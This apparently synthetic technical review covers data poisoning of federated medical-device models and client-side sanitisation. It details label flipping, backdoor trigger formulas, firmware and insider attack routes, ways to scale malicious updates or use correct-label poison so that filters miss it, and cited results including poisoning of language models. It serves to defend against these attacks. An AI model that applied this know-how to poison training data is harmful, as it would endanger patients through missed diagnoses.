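# Federated Data Sanitisation Against Poisoning in Medical Device Networks

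## Medical device networks, federated learning and training data

The Internet of Medical Things (IoMT) is the network of medical and wearable devices, gateways and servers that collect and exchange health data. The devices include wristbands, ECG patches and bedside monitors, and machine learning models turn their readings into early warnings, diagnoses and treatment advice. Federated learning trains one shared model across many data holders without gathering their records in one place. Each holder trains on its own data and sends out only the resulting change to the model. Hospitals and device makers use it because privacy law and patient confidentiality often keep them from pooling records. However, nobody can inspect all the training data, so false or damaged records can enter training unnoticed. Data sanitisation means finding such records and removing or repairing them before training.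 Federated data sanitisation does this while the records stay with their holders.

### From a chest patch to a model

A heart-rhythm recording passes through all three layers of an IoMT network. In the sensor layer, an adhesive patch might measure the heart's voltage 500 times a second, producing 5,000 numbers in ten seconds. A twelve-lead hospital ECG at the same rate would produce 60,000. Because the patch has a small battery and little memory, it sends the recording by short-range radio to the gateway layer, which may be a phone, a home hub or a bedside monitor. Software on the gateway cuts the stream into windows, smooths out noise, adds a time and a patient identifier, and forwards the result. In the server layer, a hospital computer or a cloud data centre stores the recording with the rest of the patient's file and runs the larger models.

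Training a model to recognise atrial fibrillation also requires a label for each recording, stating whether the condition is present. Federated learning began on phones, where ordinary use often produces the labels. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) point out in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* that typed text already contains the next word that a keyboard model should predict. An ECG has to be labelled separately, by a cardiologist who reads it, a program that proposes a diagnosis, or a clerk who copies a code from a discharge letter. Signal and label therefore reach the training set by different routes, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

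Training can run at more than one level of the network. In *Federated Learning for Privacy Preservation in Smart Healthcare Systems*, Ali, Naeem and colleagues (2022) sketch an architecture in which home devices, mobile devices and hospital monitoring systems each train a local model and exchange it with one central server. A wearable patch is usually too small to train a model, so the client, meaning the participant that trains on its own data, is more often the phone, the gateway or the hospital.

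### One round of federated learning

The standard method is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. The server holds the current model, a long list of numbers (parameters) written $w_t$, where $t$ counts the rounds. It picks a random fraction $C$ of the $K$ clients, a set called $S_t$, and sends them $w_t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ records. It splits them into batches of $B$ records and works through the whole collection $E$ times, changing its copy of the model after every batch $b$:

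$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell(w; b)$ is the model's error on the batch, $\nabla$ marks the gradient (the direction in which that error grows fastest), and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A hospital with 22,400 recordings and batches of 32 takes 700 such steps in one pass. It then returns its version of the model, $w_{t+1}^{k}$, and the server combines all the versions it receives. This combining is called aggregation:

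$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_t}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

The new model is an average of the clients' models, weighted by each client's number of records. (McMahan and colleagues write the sum over all $K$ clients, which is equivalent when every client takes part.) Because the weights add up to one, the server could get the same result by taking the weighted average of the clients' updates, the differences $w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$, and adding it to $w_t$.

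McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same parameters, but it performed poorly when they had started from different random ones. This is why every round begins with the server sending all participants the same $w_t$.

The formula includes no check on the records, and even $n_k$ is only the number that the client reports. McMahan and colleagues knew that a working system would have clients that send corrupted updates, but they considered the problem beyond the scope of their paper.

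### Thousands of devices or a handful of hospitals

Researchers call training across many small devices "cross-device" and training across a few institutions "cross-silo". McMahan and colleagues had the cross-device case in mind, with far more clients than records per client. They expected each client to join only when it was charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and then for a few rounds a day. Hospital federations are quite different. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews one study with eight hospitals as clients, for planning heart-valve procedures from CT scans, and another with sixteen, for predicting deaths after such procedures.

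Bad data from one hospital can do more damage than bad data from one phone, largely because the hospital carries more weight in the average. If ten thousand phones hold similar amounts of data and all take part, each contributes a ten-thousandth of the average. *FedCVD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of heart data from several institutions, whose ECG part has four clients with 83,921 recordings between them. Under FedAvg, which weights clients by how much data they hold, the largest client, from Shaoxing in China, would carry about 43% of the average and the smallest, from the southeastern United States, about 7%. But a hospital is also a known party that can sign a contract. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) advises a written agreement before training starts, including a plan for what to do after a poisoning,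 such as rolling the model back to an earlier version. Negotiating such an agreement with ten thousand people who wear sensor patches seems impractical.

Data also differs between clients. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's records are a random sample from the same population. The error on one client's data then equals, on average, the error on all clients' data, and local training moves the model in roughly the right direction. With non-IID data, the local error can be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the overall error.

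Medical data is non-IID almost by nature, and FedCVD shows how much sources can differ. Patients average about 50 years old at the Shandong hospital and 58 to 61 at the other three sources. The most common label is a normal tracing in the Shandong and German data, and sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat, in the Shaoxing and American data. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on each source alone and tested it on all four, using micro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false diagnoses. The Shandong model's score fell from 85.8 on its own source to 52.7 on the German recordings, and the Shaoxing model's fell from 88.1 to 17.0. A model trained with FedAvg across all four sources scored 67.9 on the combined test, compared with 80.0 for a model trained on the pooled data.

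Part of this gap comes from coding habits rather than from the patients. The table that Zhang and colleagues use to translate each database's diagnostic codes into a common set has no entry for "normal" in either the Shaoxing or the American data. An honest hospital's data can therefore look very odd to an outsider, which makes a dishonest hospital harder to detect.

### Models of patients and models of network traffic

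Federated learning in the IoMT is used to train two different kinds of model, and Ali and colleagues mention both. Clinical models learn from patient signals, such as an ECG or a chest image, and their output concerns a person's health. Intrusion detectors learn from features of network traffic, such as the size and timing of data packets, and classify a connection as normal or part of an attack.

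Much of the published evidence on "IoMT poisoning" concerns intrusion detectors. It is useful because clinical models share the same training procedure and many of the same defences, but a result for one kind of model is at best a hint about the other. A poisoned intrusion detector can let an attacker onto the network, while a poisoned clinical model can miss an arrhythmia. There is also no strong reason to expect a filter tuned to packet counts to work equally well on heartbeats, which vary between healthy people and change with age, exercise and medication.

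### Bad data, and two places to stop it

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. In label flipping, the attacker gives a recording a false label without changing the recording itself. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training inputs and labels them falsely, so that the model later gives wrong outputs only when the trigger is present. Corrupted data, by contrast, is wrong by accident, because of a loose electrode, a transmission error or a mislabelled record.

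Such accidents can happen without carelessness. The ultrasound part of FedCVD combines images from a French hospital, which outlined three structures of the heart, with images from two sources that each outlined only one. Those two sources label everything else as background, including structures that the French hospital marked as heart. Each set of labels is reasonable on its own, but a model trained on all of them receives contradictory labels. A sanitiser should handle such data too, though repairing it makes more sense than removing it.

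A defence can act before aggregation, either on the samples inside the client or on the updates at the server. Data sanitisation works inside the client, where a program can examine the signal, the label and whether the two match. It suits an honest client with poisoned data, such as a hospital that follows the protocol but whose records somebody else has tampered with. It does nothing against a malicious client, which the attacker controls, because the attacker can skip the filter and report that it ran.

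In update screening, the server excludes suspect updates or gives them less weight, without needing the client's cooperation. But the server has much less information to work with than the client does. Forty false labels among 22,400 recordings reach it only as part of the sum of 700 training steps, and secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the total of all updates, would hide even each client's sum. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Try to Avoid Attacks*, also object that comparing client models takes a lot of computation when the models are large and makes the shared model somewhat less accurate. They were proposing their own client-side filter, so they had an interest in the comparison, but the server's limited information is a problem whether or not their objections hold.

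### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. If an attacker wants atrial fibrillation to pass as normal whenever a trigger is present, and the model classifies 450 of 500 such recordings as normal, the rate is 90%. An evaluation needs both measures because a well-made backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. It also needs both for an unattacked model, which may classify 5% of the same recordings as normal through ordinary error. That 5% is the baseline for judging a defence.

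Clean accuracy can hide a medical model's failure to detect rare conditions. If one recording in a hundred shows a dangerous rhythm, a model that never detects it can still be 99% accurate. FedCVD shows a milder form of the problem, with FedAvg scoring only 50.8 out of 100 on a measure that counts rare and common diagnoses equally.

The filter itself needs separate measures. Precision is the share of removed samples that really were bad, and recall is the share of bad samples that the filter removed:

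$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the bad samples removed, $FP$ the good samples removed by mistake, and $FN$ the bad samples left in. If 200 of 10,000 recordings are poisoned and a filter removes 300, of which 180 are poisoned, the filter's recall is 90% and its precision is 60%. Training then goes ahead with 20 poisoned recordings still in the set and 120 good ones missing. Whether that result is acceptable depends on which good recordings were lost. Recall alone is a poor measure of a filter, because one that removes every recording has perfect recall.

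### How far practice has gone beyond simulation

Most published work on federated learning in health care never trained a model across separate hospitals. In *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, Santos and Keane (2026) propose a six-level scale for how real a study's federation is. Level 0 has no federation. At Level 1, researchers split one dataset into simulated hospitals, and at Level 2 they pool data from several real sites before splitting it again. Real federation starts at Level 3, where institutions keep their records and exchange only updates, with much manual work. Level 4 adds standard infrastructure and automation, and Level 5 means continuous training inside live clinical systems. By this scale, the ECG experiments in FedCVD, whose subtitle includes "real-world", belong at Level 2 because users download all four databases and simulate the federation.

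Counts of federated learning studies with real-world use vary with the definition. Santos and Keane cite a 2024 review in which 5.2% of studies had real clinical application. In cancer imaging, Shi, Li and Cai (2026), in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, found that 6 of 68 studies (8.8%) had trained across real, distributed sites. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review from January 2026, puts real-world clinical deployment at 13%. Li and colleagues report a much higher share for cardiovascular disease, where 9 of 22 studies used real multi-site data, 5 used a partly distributed setup and 8 relied mainly on simulation. Their criterion, that clients be independent institutions or clinically distinct sites, seems looser than Level 3. Even so, they found no study with a complete plan for monitoring or updating its model after deployment, and they rate ECG screening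 among the less mature applications.

The evidence for wearables is even more limited. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches*, which covers 17 studies on mental-health risk, reports mostly small or simulated groups of clients and only a few pilots on real smartphones or embedded devices. Nevertheless, the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for exchanging health data across borders, is testing a federated model, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*.

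In a simulation, a researcher who splits up a dataset and poisons part of it knows which samples are bad, and can calculate a filter's precision and recall exactly. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) report in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that the way researchers split a dataset also changes how similar the clients' updates are and how quickly training reaches a given accuracy. In a working federation of hospitals, nobody knows which samples are bad, and the differences between sites come from their patients, devices and coding habits.

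## How bad data gets into a medical device network

A reading passes through several devices, programs and people before a model learns from it, and an intruder or a fault can change it at each step. Whether a filter on the client can counter the change depends on who controls the client afterwards.

### Who controls the client

An honest client with poisoned data still runs any filter that the federation requires, so the false records must get past it for the attack to work. With a malicious client, the attacker can skip the filter, train on invented records, alter the update after training, or overstate the record count $n_k$ to gain a larger share of the average.

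Whether a hospital counts as an honest or a malicious client depends on who controls its training software and has little to do with motive. If a technician mislabels scans out of spite but cannot touch the training program, the hospital is still an honest client. It becomes a malicious client when an intruder takes over the computer that trains the model, even if all the staff mean well.

The same intrusion can produce either an honest client with poisoned data or a malicious client, depending on where training happens. Suppose an attacker takes over a patient's phone. If the phone only relays readings to a hospital, which trains the model, the hospital is an honest client and its filter may catch the poisoned data. If the phone itself trains the model, it is a malicious client, and the attacker can switch its filter off. A federation that trains on phones and home hubs therefore has many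 more places where an attacker can do this than one that trains only in hospitals.

### From the sensor to the gateway

Sensor readings go wrong mostly by accident. An electrode slips, a finger clip reads a cold hand, or a nurse connects the monitor to the wrong patient's file. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan et al., 2025) cites a study of adverse event reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Over 80% of the reported events with devices that use machine learning involved data acquisition, with readings missing or wrong. A filter will probably have to handle far more faults than attacks. An attacker needs only physical access to the patient or the sensor to falsify a reading, but can affect only one device at a time. A hospital that trains on faulty or falsified readings is still an honest client.

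Firmware is the software built into a device, and it determines which readings the device sends. The manufacturer can change it, and so can anyone who gains control of the update channel or exploits a flaw. One change can reach every device of the same model, and the false readings arrive in the correct format from a genuine device. Here too the hospital remains an honest client, unless the device with the altered firmware does its own training.

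An intruder on the radio link has to be within range, which for Bluetooth usually means the same room or the next one. Interference can also drop or garble part of a signal without an intruder. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 FDA-authorised devices that use machine learning, and judged 11 of them open to false data from connected equipment. The possible entry points included Bluetooth for a blood-glucose system and a breathing test, portable ECG monitors for a program that detects arrhythmias, and the phone's operating system for an app that sets insulin doses. They worked from known vulnerabilities and did not attack the devices. They studied false readings that mislead a trained model when it makes a prediction, but the same readings would reach training if the hospital stored them and later trained on its records.

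At the gateway, a wrong clock or a swapped patient identifier can attach an accurate recording to the wrong time or the wrong person. The gateway also passes readings on through a messaging protocol, a set of rules for exchanging data between machines. If the protocol does not verify the sender, any machine on the same network can submit readings under a device's name. An attacker then needs control of only one machine on the hospital network, and many are vulnerable. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice that about 53% of networked devices in hospitals, medical and otherwise, have known critical vulnerabilities. They also cite a survey of more than 966 medical devices that found 993 vulnerabilities, 160 of them with publicly available exploits. A hijacked gateway is a malicious client if it trains the model itself, but if it only relays data, the hospital that trains on that data is still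 an honest client.

### From the patient record to the federated server

Falsifying a stored record may not require hacking. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list radiology technicians, pathology staff, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could do it with their ordinary access. They also describe an attack that needs no insider, in which 200 to 500 recruits would visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. Transcription software would then accurately enter the false histories into the records. They estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000, and found no precedent for it. In both cases the hospital takes part in federated training honestly, but its data is poisoned.

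Anyone who can edit the diagnosis field can flip a label, and a tired cardiologist or a coding clerk can do the same by mistake. A program that proposes diagnoses is a greater worry when several hospitals use it, because an error in the program would appear at all of them. No hospital's labels would look odd beside the others', and each hospital's filter would compare bad labels with more bad labels, even though no hospital had tampered with its data.

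A software supplier can reach many hospitals at once, and one component can spread widely. In July 2026, for example, Philips told customers in its *Security Advisories* (2026) that it was following a government warning about a vulnerability in DCMTK, a toolkit that much medical imaging software contains. Philips did not report that anyone had altered images. To exploit this reach, an attacker would need access to a supplier's development or update system. Tampered software for collecting or converting readings gives honest clients poisoned data. Tampered training software turns every hospital that installs it into a malicious client without its knowledge. A supplier can also deliver a pre-trained model that already contains a backdoor. Every client may then be honest and every record clean, so data sanitisation has no poisoned records to find.

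Whoever controls the federated server can change the shared model directly. This takes administrator access at the coordinating institution or its cloud provider. An ordinary mistake, such as sending clients the wrong version of the model, could also spoil a training round for everyone. A compromised server belongs to neither client setting. Filters on the clients do not protect against it, and update screening normally runs on the server. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, excludes attacks on the server as a different category of threat. That is a reasonable limit for a study of poisoning, but a hospital still has to trust or check its server.

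### The Contec patient monitors

On January 30, 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned hospitals about a "backdoor" in the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that tracks ECG, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. The term here means a hidden way into the device, which is different from the backdoor that poisoning plants in a model.

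According to CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), all three versions of the patient monitor's firmware that CISA examined contained a function that contacts a fixed internet address registered to a university. The function could fetch files from that address and overwrite the monitor's software without checking where the files came from. In CISA's test on a simulated network with a fake patient, the monitor began sending the patient's details to the address as soon as it had started, and it sent sensor data the same way.

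FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) warns that an intruder who controls a monitor remotely could also corrupt its data. Both agencies added that an attack could hit every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time. A sanitisation filter that looks for unusual readings works best when most readings are sound. If all the monitors on a ward drift in the same direction, the false readings may look normal.

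CISA thought it very unlikely that the function was an ordinary update mechanism, since it neither verified the files nor recorded which ones it had replaced. *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, by the device-security company Claroty, concludes instead that Contec most likely built an insecure product without malicious intent. Claroty's researchers bought a monitor and took it apart. They found the address in the manuals, which told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. They could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it booted, and no server at the address was offering update files.

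The manuals are good evidence, because a manufacturer is unlikely to print a secret address in them. They don't explain why the update function lacks basic checks, though carelessness could. CISA's team saw the monitor try to reach the university's address but saw nothing coming back from it. WLRN's *Florida's AG sues Chinese maker of patient monitors, alleging cybersecurity risks* (2025) reports that Florida's attorney general sued Contec and its reseller Epsimed in June 2025 for deceptive business practices, citing the alleged backdoor.

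The intent hardly matters to anyone who trains a model on the readings. Claroty's researchers showed at a conference in 2022 that an intruder could take over the monitor and fake a patient's vital signs. A pre-release firmware version that Contec sent to CISA in December 2024 still contained the function. The patch that the FDA announced in July 2025 removes networking from the monitor, so staff can read it only at the bedside. A patched monitor can no longer send any readings, true or false, to a training set over the network.

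### How few samples an attacker needs

Abtahi and colleagues built eight attack scenarios from 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025. They did not attack a working system. The success rates they give come from other researchers' laboratory experiments, and the scenarios and detection times are their own judgement. They state that none of the eight scenarios is a documented incident.

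Abtahi and colleagues' main finding is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a medical model, typically with an attack success rate of 60% or more. The table lists the eight scenarios and the team's confidence in each.

| Scenario | Poisoned samples assumed | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider adds images to a pneumonia detector's training data | 250–300 in a million | 6–12 months | Medium |
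| Insider skews feedback to a clinical language model | 100–200 in 1,000–5,000 | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Insider fakes feedback to an operating-room scheduler | Not specified | 3–6 months | Medium |
| One of 20–50 institutions poisons a federated pathology model | Not specified | Over a year | Medium |
| Recruited patients recite scripted histories | 200–500 patients | Over a year, or never | Low |
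| Insider alters past transplant records | 500–1,000 in over 100,000 | 3–5 years | Low |
| Insider alters records of triage in a crisis | 300–500 | Over a year | Low |
| Attacker poisons a supplier's pre-trained model | 1,000–2,000 | Over a year | Medium |

Abtahi and colleagues reserved "high" confidence for scenarios directly supported by studies relevant to health care, and none of the eight qualified. Their summary estimate of the detection delay, 6 to 12 months, matches only two rows of the table. Elsewhere they give 6 to 24 months, and in the conclusion "often 12-24+ months". These ranges are informed guesses, and a hospital should not treat them as measurements when planning.

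Abtahi and colleagues claim that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the data. They write that poisoning an image classifier takes roughly 200 to 400 images, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. They attribute this to repetition. Over three to five passes through the data, 250 poisoned samples expose the model to the attacker's pattern 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean images there are.

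This is plausible for a backdoor, because clean images do not contain the trigger and training on them does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. More clean data should help against label flipping without a trigger. If an attacker marks 250 recordings of atrial fibrillation as normal and the training set has 100,000 similar recordings with the right label, the correct labels contradict the false ones.

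Federated averaging also weakens the explanation. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 institutions with 20,000 samples each, one of which contributes 250 poisoned samples. In pooled training, each poisoned sample changes the shared model directly. Under FedAvg it changes only one institution's copy, and the server then scales down that institution's update. If $\delta$ is the part of the update that comes from the poisoned samples, the shared model receives

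$$\frac{n_k}{n_t}\,\delta = \frac{20{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\,\delta = 0.02\,\delta$$

With 100 institutions of the same size, it would receive $0.01\,\delta$. To a first approximation, adding clean hospitals therefore dilutes the poison in each round. A malicious client could compensate by enlarging its update, but someone who can only tamper with records has no direct way to do this.

The evidence for the claim also bears only indirectly on medical devices. Abtahi and colleagues rely heavily on an October 2025 preprint about language models, and they acknowledge that published experiments stop at models of 13 billion parameters. They are concerned that larger models may behave differently, but a small ECG classifier differs at least as much from the models in those experiments. Only one of the six groups of experiments they tabulate involves federation, and it is a simulation with a single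 malicious client and 250 poisoned samples. For this simulation they cite a paper on instruction tuning (teaching a language model to follow instructions), which they also cite for non-federated training. Two of their own scenarios assume up to 1,000 and 2,000 samples, respectively.

A tiny share of poisoned data therefore does not guarantee safety, but there is no good reason to treat 100 or 500 poisoned samples as a threshold for a federated heart monitor. The example of the 50 institutions also gives a reason to filter on the client. Abtahi and colleagues describe the 250 poisoned samples as invisible to statistical anomaly detection because they make up 0.025% of the combined data. A local filter at the institution that holds them would search one-fiftieth as much data, of which they make up about 1.25%.

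### Tracing the source under privacy rules

Abtahi and colleagues argue that federated learning makes it harder to trace poisoning to its source. Each institution sees only its own data, the model updates contain too many numbers for a person to audit, and many hospitals lack staff who could tell a malicious update from an unusual one. They estimate that privacy protections in the European Health Data Space could delay detection by 12 to 24 months.

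Bad data is hardest to trace when secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Without it, the server can match each update to the client that sent it and compare the model with and without a suspected client's update, which may identify the hospital. Finding the altered record and the person who changed it still requires someone inside the hospital with access to the data and a log of who edited what.

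In the preprint, Abtahi and colleagues wrote that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, "paradoxically might shield attackers from detection". To notice that several hundred patients are telling the same scripted story, an investigator has to compare records across patients and perhaps across hospitals. Both laws restrict such comparisons, and the evidence that might justify one may come only from making it.

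The journal version is milder and more convincing. In it, Abtahi and colleagues point out that both laws allow some processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and they call the difficulties operational hurdles that hospitals can overcome. They say many hospitals avoid large-scale checks of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. A filter that examines records on the hospital's own computers avoids part of the problem, since no record leaves the building. It would still miss a scheme spread so thinly that each hospital sees only a few of the false patients.

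### Confirmed cases and other attacks

Abtahi and colleagues describe no confirmed poisoning of a medical model in clinical use, federated or otherwise. Their nearest precedent is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a supplier's software before it reached thousands of organisations. That attack shows that attacking through a supplier is practical, but it did not involve training data. In the Contec case, the FDA said it knew of no cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths linked to the vulnerabilities, and neither its notice nor CISA's mentions a model trained on the monitors' readings.

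A lack of reported cases would be only weak evidence of safety, because a poisoned model's errors could pass for ordinary mistakes or for known disparities between groups of patients, and few federated models have reached clinical use. The scenarios help rank the routes by the access each one requires. It would also be wrong to treat them as a forecast, because they cannot show how often anyone uses each route.

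Other attacks on health care are well documented. *FedMamba-IoMT* (Al-Sharo, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) cites a US study in which hacking rose from 4% to 81% of health care data breaches between 2010 and 2024. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, also threatens data integrity, because an intruder who can encrypt records can often alter them. Restoring an old backup may also bring back errors that staff had already corrected. Denial of service, which overloads or crashes a device, leaves gaps in recordings. It can also knock clients out of a training round, which gives the remaining clients, including any malicious ones, more weight in the average. Researchers have reconstructed individual training samples from shared gradients, so updates can leak patient data too. Secure aggregation makes such leaks harder, but it also makes updates harder to screen.

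## What poisoned data does to the shared model

Training treats every label as correct, so each step moves the model's answer closer to the recorded label, whether a cardiologist or an intruder entered it. What the model learns from a poisoned record depends on which part of the record the attacker changed, and the updates from other clients affect how much of this reaches the shared model.

### What changes in a sample

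A training sample is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the recording and $y$ is its label. Label flipping changes $y$ but not $x$. If an attacker relabels recordings of atrial fibrillation as normal, the model learns to classify this irregular rhythm as normal. The error can then affect any patient with the condition, without the attacker altering that patient's recording. An attacker who only wants to make the model less accurate overall can flip labels in every class.

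A backdoor changes the recording as well as the label. The standard formula is

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,p, \qquad y' = y_{\text{target}}$$

The pattern $p$ is the trigger, and the mask $m$ determines where and how strongly it appears. The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each point of the recording, and the multiplication works point by point. The pattern replaces the recording where $m$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged where $m$ is 0. In a ten-second recording of 5,000 points, a mask that is 1 at 50 consecutive points and 0 elsewhere replaces a tenth of a second with, for example, a small spike. If the mask is 0.1 at those points, a reading of 1.0 millivolts where the pattern has 0.2 becomes $0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$ millivolts, a change few people would notice.

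The attacker adds the spike to some recordings of atrial fibrillation and labels them normal. The model still learns to recognise the condition from the untouched recordings, but it also learns to treat the spike as a sign of a normal recording. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) uses a simpler formula, $x + \epsilon$, which adds the trigger to the signal without replacing any of it. A trigger can also be something that already occurs in the data. In an ECG, it might be the electrical interference typical of one model of patch. Every patient who wears that patch would then set off the backdoor without further action by the attacker.

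An attacker can mix the two methods, for instance by relabelling 200 unaltered recordings of atrial fibrillation and another 200 with the spike added. The first group makes the model worse at detecting the condition in general, and the second makes it miss the condition when the spike is present. However, the general loss of detection shows up in ordinary testing, which may lead someone to find the backdoor.

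Poisoning can also leave every label correct. A crude attack adds noise to the recordings so that the model learns less from them. A more careful attacker adds the spike only to recordings that really are normal. A cardiologist who checked the labels would find no mistake, yet the model may learn to associate the spike with a normal heart. This usually works less well than a false label, because a normal recording already contains enough evidence for the model to learn its label without the spike. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that attackers in federated learning don't have to keep their labels correct, since the victim cannot see their data. A filter on the client can compare each label with its signal, which removes that advantage and gives attackers a reason to prefer poison with correct labels.

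Falsified sensor series need separate treatment because the label often comes from the series itself. For example, a model might read the last 12 values from a glucose sensor and predict the next one, which serves as the label. If the training windows advance by one reading at a time, a single false value corrupts 13 samples, 12 as an input and one as the label. An attacker who raises every low reading to a safe level leaves the model with no examples of dangerously low glucose, so it cannot learn to predict it. An attacker can also replay an old stretch of data, freeze the signal, or shift its timestamps so that a fall in oxygen no longer lines up with the event that caused it.

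### How averaging dilutes poison

Suppose ten clients of equal size train a model with a single parameter. Honest clients find that the parameter should rise and send an update of +1, while clients with poisoned data send −1. If $a$ of the ten are poisoned, the average is

$$\frac{(10 - a)(+1) + a(-1)}{10} = 1 - \frac{2a}{10}$$

The average is 0.8 with one poisoned client, 0.4 with three and 0 with five, when the model stops learning. With six, the parameter moves in the attacker's direction.

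The example so far assumes that all of a poisoned client's data is poisoned. If only a share $s$ of its samples is bad, its update is roughly $(1 - s)(+1) + s(-1) = 1 - 2s$. If a share $q$ of the clients is poisoned to this degree, the average becomes $1 - 2qs$. One client with all its data poisoned does about as much harm as ten clients with a tenth of theirs poisoned, and both leave an average of 0.8. But a filter on the client has no clean data for comparison in the first case, while in the second it can compare each bad sample with nine good ones.

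Equal weights are also an assumption. In the four-source ECG benchmark FedCVD, the largest client would have about 43% of the weight in the average. If that client sent −1 while the others sent +1, the result would be $0.57 - 0.43 = 0.14$. If only the smallest client, with about 7%, sent −1, the result would be 0.86. A malicious client that enlarged its update to −9 could cancel nine equally weighted honest clients. However, *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with SMPC Model Verification Against Poisoning Attack* (2023), which tests label flipping for health care systems, notes that the attacker must tune such scaling carefully to avoid ruining the training or being detected.

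### Why a backdoor can survive dilution

When an attacker flips labels, the honest clients' updates of +1 help offset the attacker's −1. But honest clients send values close to 0 for a parameter that responds only to the trigger, because their recordings don't contain it. If one client in ten is poisoned, the average update to that parameter is about −0.1. This change is small, but the honest updates don't offset it. If the same client sends −1 in each of ten rounds, the total change reaches about −1.

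In a real network, the parameters that respond to the trigger also process ordinary recordings, so training by honest clients gradually overwrites the attacker's changes. If this training erased half of the accumulated change each round, the total in the example would never fall below −0.2, which may be too little to alter any diagnosis. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on how often the poisoned client takes part and how much the trigger overlaps with ordinary signals.

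Hallaji and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters, clothing images and small photographs, with 50 clients, of which between 2% and 20% were malicious. Their backdoors defeated several defences when a number of clients took part, but a backdoor from a single client had hardly any effect on the shared model, even under plain FedAvg. They attribute this to the subtlety of their triggers, so a more conspicuous trigger might have worked better. The result is still evidence against assuming that a few hundred samples at one hospital are enough to plant a backdoor in any federation.

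### Measured damage from label flipping

The best-known measurements of label flipping come from Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. They divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, equally and at random among 50 simulated clients, five of which trained in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients relabelled all their photographs of one class but ran the training program correctly, so a filter could not distinguish them from honest clients whose data had been poisoned.

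The table shows the results when the malicious clients labelled their dogs as cats. Recall here means the share of dogs the model recognises, which doctors call sensitivity. The number of false labels follows from the equal split, which gave each client about 100 dogs.

| Malicious clients out of 50 | False labels, approximately | Loss of recall for dogs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
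| 2 | 200 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 500 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 25.4 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 49.5 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 69.2 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 69.2 |

The damage grew faster than the number of attackers. Tripling the number of malicious clients from 5 to 15 caused about six times the loss. With 20, the model recognised no dogs, even though three in five dogs in the training data still had the right label. The one-parameter example is too simple to predict this. A hospital should not assume that it is safe just because most labels are correct.

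Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, even though recall for dogs fell to zero. In the runs with five malicious clients, the other eight classes hardly changed.

Tolpegin and colleagues varied only the number of malicious clients. Each malicious client flipped every label in the chosen class, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when many clients each have a few false labels. The researchers also gave all clients similar data. With non-IID data, a hospital that treats most of the patients with a rare condition could do far more harm by mislabelling those cases, because few other clients would have correct examples.

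If malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually did about as well as one trained without them. Late poisoning did more harm, and much depended on which clients trained in the last round. The model recognised 73.1% of dogs when that round had only honest clients and 57.5% when it had at least one malicious client. On a second dataset, of clothing images, the figures for coats were 89.6% and 51.5%. If five of 50 clients were malicious and each round used five clients chosen at random, about 42% of rounds would include at least one malicious client. In a federation where every hospital trains in every round, the last round would always include any poisoned hospital.

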